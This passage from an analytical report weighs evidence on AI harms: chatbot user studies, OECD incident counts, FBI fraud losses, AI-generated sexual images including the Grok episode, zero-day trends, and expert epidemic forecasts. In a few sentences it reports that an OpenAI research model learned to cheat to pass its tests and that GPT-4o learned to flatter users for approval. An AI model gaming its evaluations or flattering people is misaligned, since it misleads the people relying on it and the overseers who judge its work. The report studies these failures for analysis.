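Cause is also hard to separate from association in studies of users. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. These conditions had small and mixed effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more.

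Clinical records can include people whom surveys miss. In a study published in 2026, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, since clinicians do not always ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, since some patients may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill.

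### Agents with tools and conversation at scale

The break-in and the deaths call for different kinds of precaution. An agent with tools can do a lot of damage in one run, but it leaves detailed logs, and its developer can isolate it, watch it and stop it. If a chatbot does harm, it does so in a very small share of a huge number of private conversations, most of which look like ordinary requests for advice or company.

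Harm that rare is hard to find before release. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal intent in a week. That would be 12,000 people, or about one user in 67,000. A developer who tested the model on 10,000 typical users for a week would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Tests that concentrate on people in crisis would find the problem much sooner, if the developer knows what to look for.

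In OpenAI's explanations of both failures, though, the company trained a model towards a measure of success that was easier to satisfy than the real goal. The research model learned to cheat to get a passing score, and GPT-4o learned to flatter people to get their approval. Neither failure required a user with bad intentions or a model with human-level ability at every task.

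## Incident counts, losses and expert forecasts

Any large-scale harm from AI should show up in totals, such as the number of incidents or the amount of money lost. Several organisations now publish such totals, and nearly all are rising. But the totals also depend on how often people notice and report the harm.

### Incidents in the news

The broadest count comes from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor covers events in which AI contributed to harm and events in which it could have. Software collects news stories, groups those about the same event and classifies each event.

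*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to about 383 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026.

A count like this rises with press attention, because the number of records depends on three things:

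records = events × share the press covers × share the software recognises.

A count of incidents taken from press reports can rise even when harm does not. If 10,000 events happen every year, the press covers 2% of them and the software recognises every one covered, the monitor has 200 records. If coverage rises to 4%, it has 400. The count can also rise because editors may now run a story about AI where they would once have run the same story about telephone fraud.

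Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents, and that changes in how the OECD collects stories can also affect the totals. That caution should also apply to their summary table, where they cite rapidly rising incident numbers as a sign of how severe criminal misuse has become.

The records also vary widely in importance. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) is the monitor's record of the attack that Google may have prevented in May 2026. A fraud that ruined a thousand families could also count as one record. The monitor is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for measuring how much harm occurs.

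### Fraud losses

Official fraud statistics record how much money victims report losing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects these reports, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was its first annual report to count AI-related losses separately. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, victims filed 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. This was 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses, and slightly less than the $929 million IC3 lists for romance scams.

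The FBI told The Register, in a comment quoted by Shadow AI Watch, that it identifies AI-related complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use. This method misses victims who didn't realise that a model wrote the messages or cloned the voice, and in the voice-cloning experiments many people couldn't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right about the overall scale, but the keyword method can also overcount. A fraudster may promise riches from an "AI trading robot" without using AI, and the victim's complaint would still mention AI. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. If half of that came from scams that only claimed to use AI, the total would fall to $577 million.

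Under-reporting could have a much larger effect. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates that the true annual total is upwards of $500 billion. The two figures may not cover the same crimes or countries, but the gap is wide enough that most losses probably go unreported. If victims reported a tenth of AI-related losses and recognised the AI in half of those, the $893 million would correspond to actual losses of nearly $18 billion.

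The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, made up 71% of AI-related losses compared with 41% of losses overall, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given scam more lucrative.

The FBI has no comparable AI figure for 2024, so nobody can calculate a trend. Total reported losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, in 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses were new that year, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The true share may be larger because many victims don't notice that AI was used, but the FBI's data cannot show whether it is, or how many of the frauds would have succeeded without AI.

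### Sexual images of real people and children

Generating sexual images requires less capability from a model than any other harm covered so far. The model only has to alter a photograph convincingly, without planning, reasoning or overcoming a defender. The harm begins when someone makes or shares the picture.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and helps remove images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category. IWF analysts examine each video, so the count does not depend on news coverage or on how victims describe the abuse. However, it is affected by where analysts look, and it may miss the most realistic videos if analysts mistake them for real recordings. Still, a 265-fold increase is hard to explain by extra searching alone, especially as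 video generators improved greatly that year.

American figures are larger and harder to interpret. Technology companies and members of the public send reports of suspected abuse to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. Several reports may concern the same child or image, and many don't establish what part AI played. Amazon, for example, has reported large numbers of abuse images that it found in data collected for training AI, and such reports are linked to AI even if none of the images were AI-generated.

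Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask possible victims directly. In February 2026, UNICEF reported that surveys in 11 countries suggested people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year. The surveys put the rate at one child in 25 in some of those countries. Children may not know about every such image, or may not want to mention it.

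The largest episode began in late December 2025 on the social network X. Users discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into the site, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or wearing even less. Grok often posted the results publicly under the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20%. The group did not examine users' requests and could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated that at least 1.8 million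 of 4.4 million images over nine days showed women in a sexualised way.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited the feature to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

Software for "undressing" people in photographs had existed since at least 2019, so the episode did not depend on a new ability. X made the tool available to a huge number of users, alongside the photographs they wanted to alter, and gave the results an audience. Kapoor and colleagues had judged in 2024 that open image models added considerable risk of this kind. The Grok figures show how much more harm a company can add by making an existing ability convenient, and how quickly it can reduce that harm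 by changing its product.

### Why more zero-days may be coming to light

The most closely watched total in hacking is the number of zero-days that attackers exploit. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, with signs that the number was stabilising.

It then rose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly averages below come from the figures in Markovic (2026), *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*:

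| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| All flaws, including those already public | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August, an exceptional month. Without August, the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10 a month, still enough to pass the 2023 record over a full year. At that rate, a month with 22 or more would be extremely rare if zero-days turned up independently, but they can cluster because one attack may use several flaws together. A single high month is therefore weak evidence of a new trend.

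Google attributes most of the fourfold rise in exploited high-risk flaws to flaws that were already public, although the rise is also consistent with the simplest explanation, that attackers are using AI to find and exploit more flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cause was rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have a model analyse a published repair than to search for an unknown flaw. exploit_agent, which was discovered after Google's report, worked this way.

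Better detection could also raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same, since a zero-day is counted only when somebody catches an attack that uses it. Attackers' AI tools may make attacks easier to catch, because the tools leave conspicuous traces.

Defenders are also discovering far more flaws. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports that Google, with help from AI, fixed 1,072 security flaws in two versions of its Chrome browser released in June 2026, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions. Across the industry, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. A company that finds a flaw in its own product may then learn that someone has been exploiting it for months, which adds a zero-day to the count even though the attacks aren't new.

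Defenders' discoveries can also lead to new attacks. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups had joined within a week. The discovery helped organisations that updated immediately but left the others more exposed than before.

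Google's figures do not distinguish between these explanations, and all of them may be partly true. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the doubling of disclosures is a poor measure of danger. The count of exploited flaws is a better one, but it doesn't measure damage, because a zero-day used to spy on a single journalist counts the same as one that lets criminals into thousands of companies.

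### A forecast with a condition attached

There is no data on epidemics started with AI's help, so researchers have turned to expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, published the main study in 2025. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was 1.5%.

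The 1.5% is a *conditional forecast*, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. It does not include any judgement about how likely the condition is. To get an overall forecast, a person has to combine both possibilities:

overall risk = (risk if the condition holds × chance that it holds) + (risk if it does not × chance that it does not).

If the experts' two figures are the risks with and without AI matching the virologists, someone who thought AI had a 25% chance of matching them would put the overall risk at 0.6% a year. Once AI has matched them, the overall risk becomes 1.5% a year.

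Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute tested the prediction with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached it by April 2025, before the study was published, so by the experts' estimates the higher risk already applied.

That reading may be too literal. An expert who imagined AI passing the test in the 2030s probably pictured a system that was also better at much else, including guiding a novice through practical work. In 2025, AI scored high on the test but provided little of that help, since that year's leading models did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. An expert who knew both results could reasonably give an estimate below 1.5%. But models have improved since then, and the trial did not test people with more training.

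The experts' median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. By their estimates, these safeguards would prevent most of the added risk. That may be too optimistic if capable open-weight models spread, because users can remove those models' safeguards, although DNA screening would still apply.

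### How wrong forecasters have been

The mistake about the virology test fits a pattern. In 2022, the same institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted AI's results on several tests. By the summer of 2025, AI had achieved results that both groups had considered unlikely:

| Result that AI achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by specialists |
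|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise would prove little, but all four errors were in the same direction. These errors are not independent, because someone who underestimates progress in general will be wrong on every test. Cotra, who studies AI progress professionally, made a similar mistake as late as January 2026, with a forecast of time horizons that looked much too low by March.

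Forecasters underestimated how much knowledge models would have but overestimated what novices could do with it. They expected far more novices with models to complete the core tasks of the laboratory trial than actually did. The risk of an epidemic depends on both factors, so the forecasting record does not show that expert estimates of the risk are too low. It does suggest that it is unsafe to rely on a dangerous ability being ten years away.

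### The severity gap

The frequent harms leave countable records, but the worst harms have not happened. This *severity gap* appears throughout the evidence on current AI. In the risk table by Qiao and colleagues, the evidence for fraud and hacking comes from many incidents, while the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from model tests and expert judgement.

The worst harms have no *base rate*, a figure for how often events of the same kind have happened. Insurers can estimate next year's house fires from past fires, but nobody can estimate the risk of AI-assisted epidemics this way. The years since GPT-4's release are too few to show much, since even if the risk were 20% a year, three years would pass without such an epidemic about half the time. Ten years would pass without one 86% of the time if the risk were 1.5% a year, and 97% of the time if it were 0.3%, so a decade without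 one would barely help to decide which of the experts' two figures was right.

The difference between those figures is 1.2 percentage points of annual risk. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. This added risk would not appear in any statistics until the year such an epidemic happened.

Insurers sometimes estimate how often large floods and storms will occur by extrapolating from smaller ones, and the same could be done for AI-assisted attacks. Suppose 100 such attacks a year each cause at least $1 million of damage. If attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, an attack costing at least $1 billion should happen about once in ten years. If attacks ten times as costly are a hundred times as rare, it should happen about once in 10,000 years. Data on small attacks alone are not enough to determine which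 assumption is closer to the truth. The extrapolation is also doubtful because states and terrorists, unlike most criminals, are not after money.

Forecasters also disagree about the worst cases. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 12%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. The institute later found that participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how worried they were about catastrophe, so the tournament's results are no reason to trust one side over the other.

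Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Near misses offer some evidence before a disaster. Airlines and their regulators study them because crashes are too rare to learn from alone, and the break-in at Hugging Face was valuable to investigators for the same reason. But Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Without such arrangements, the public depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.
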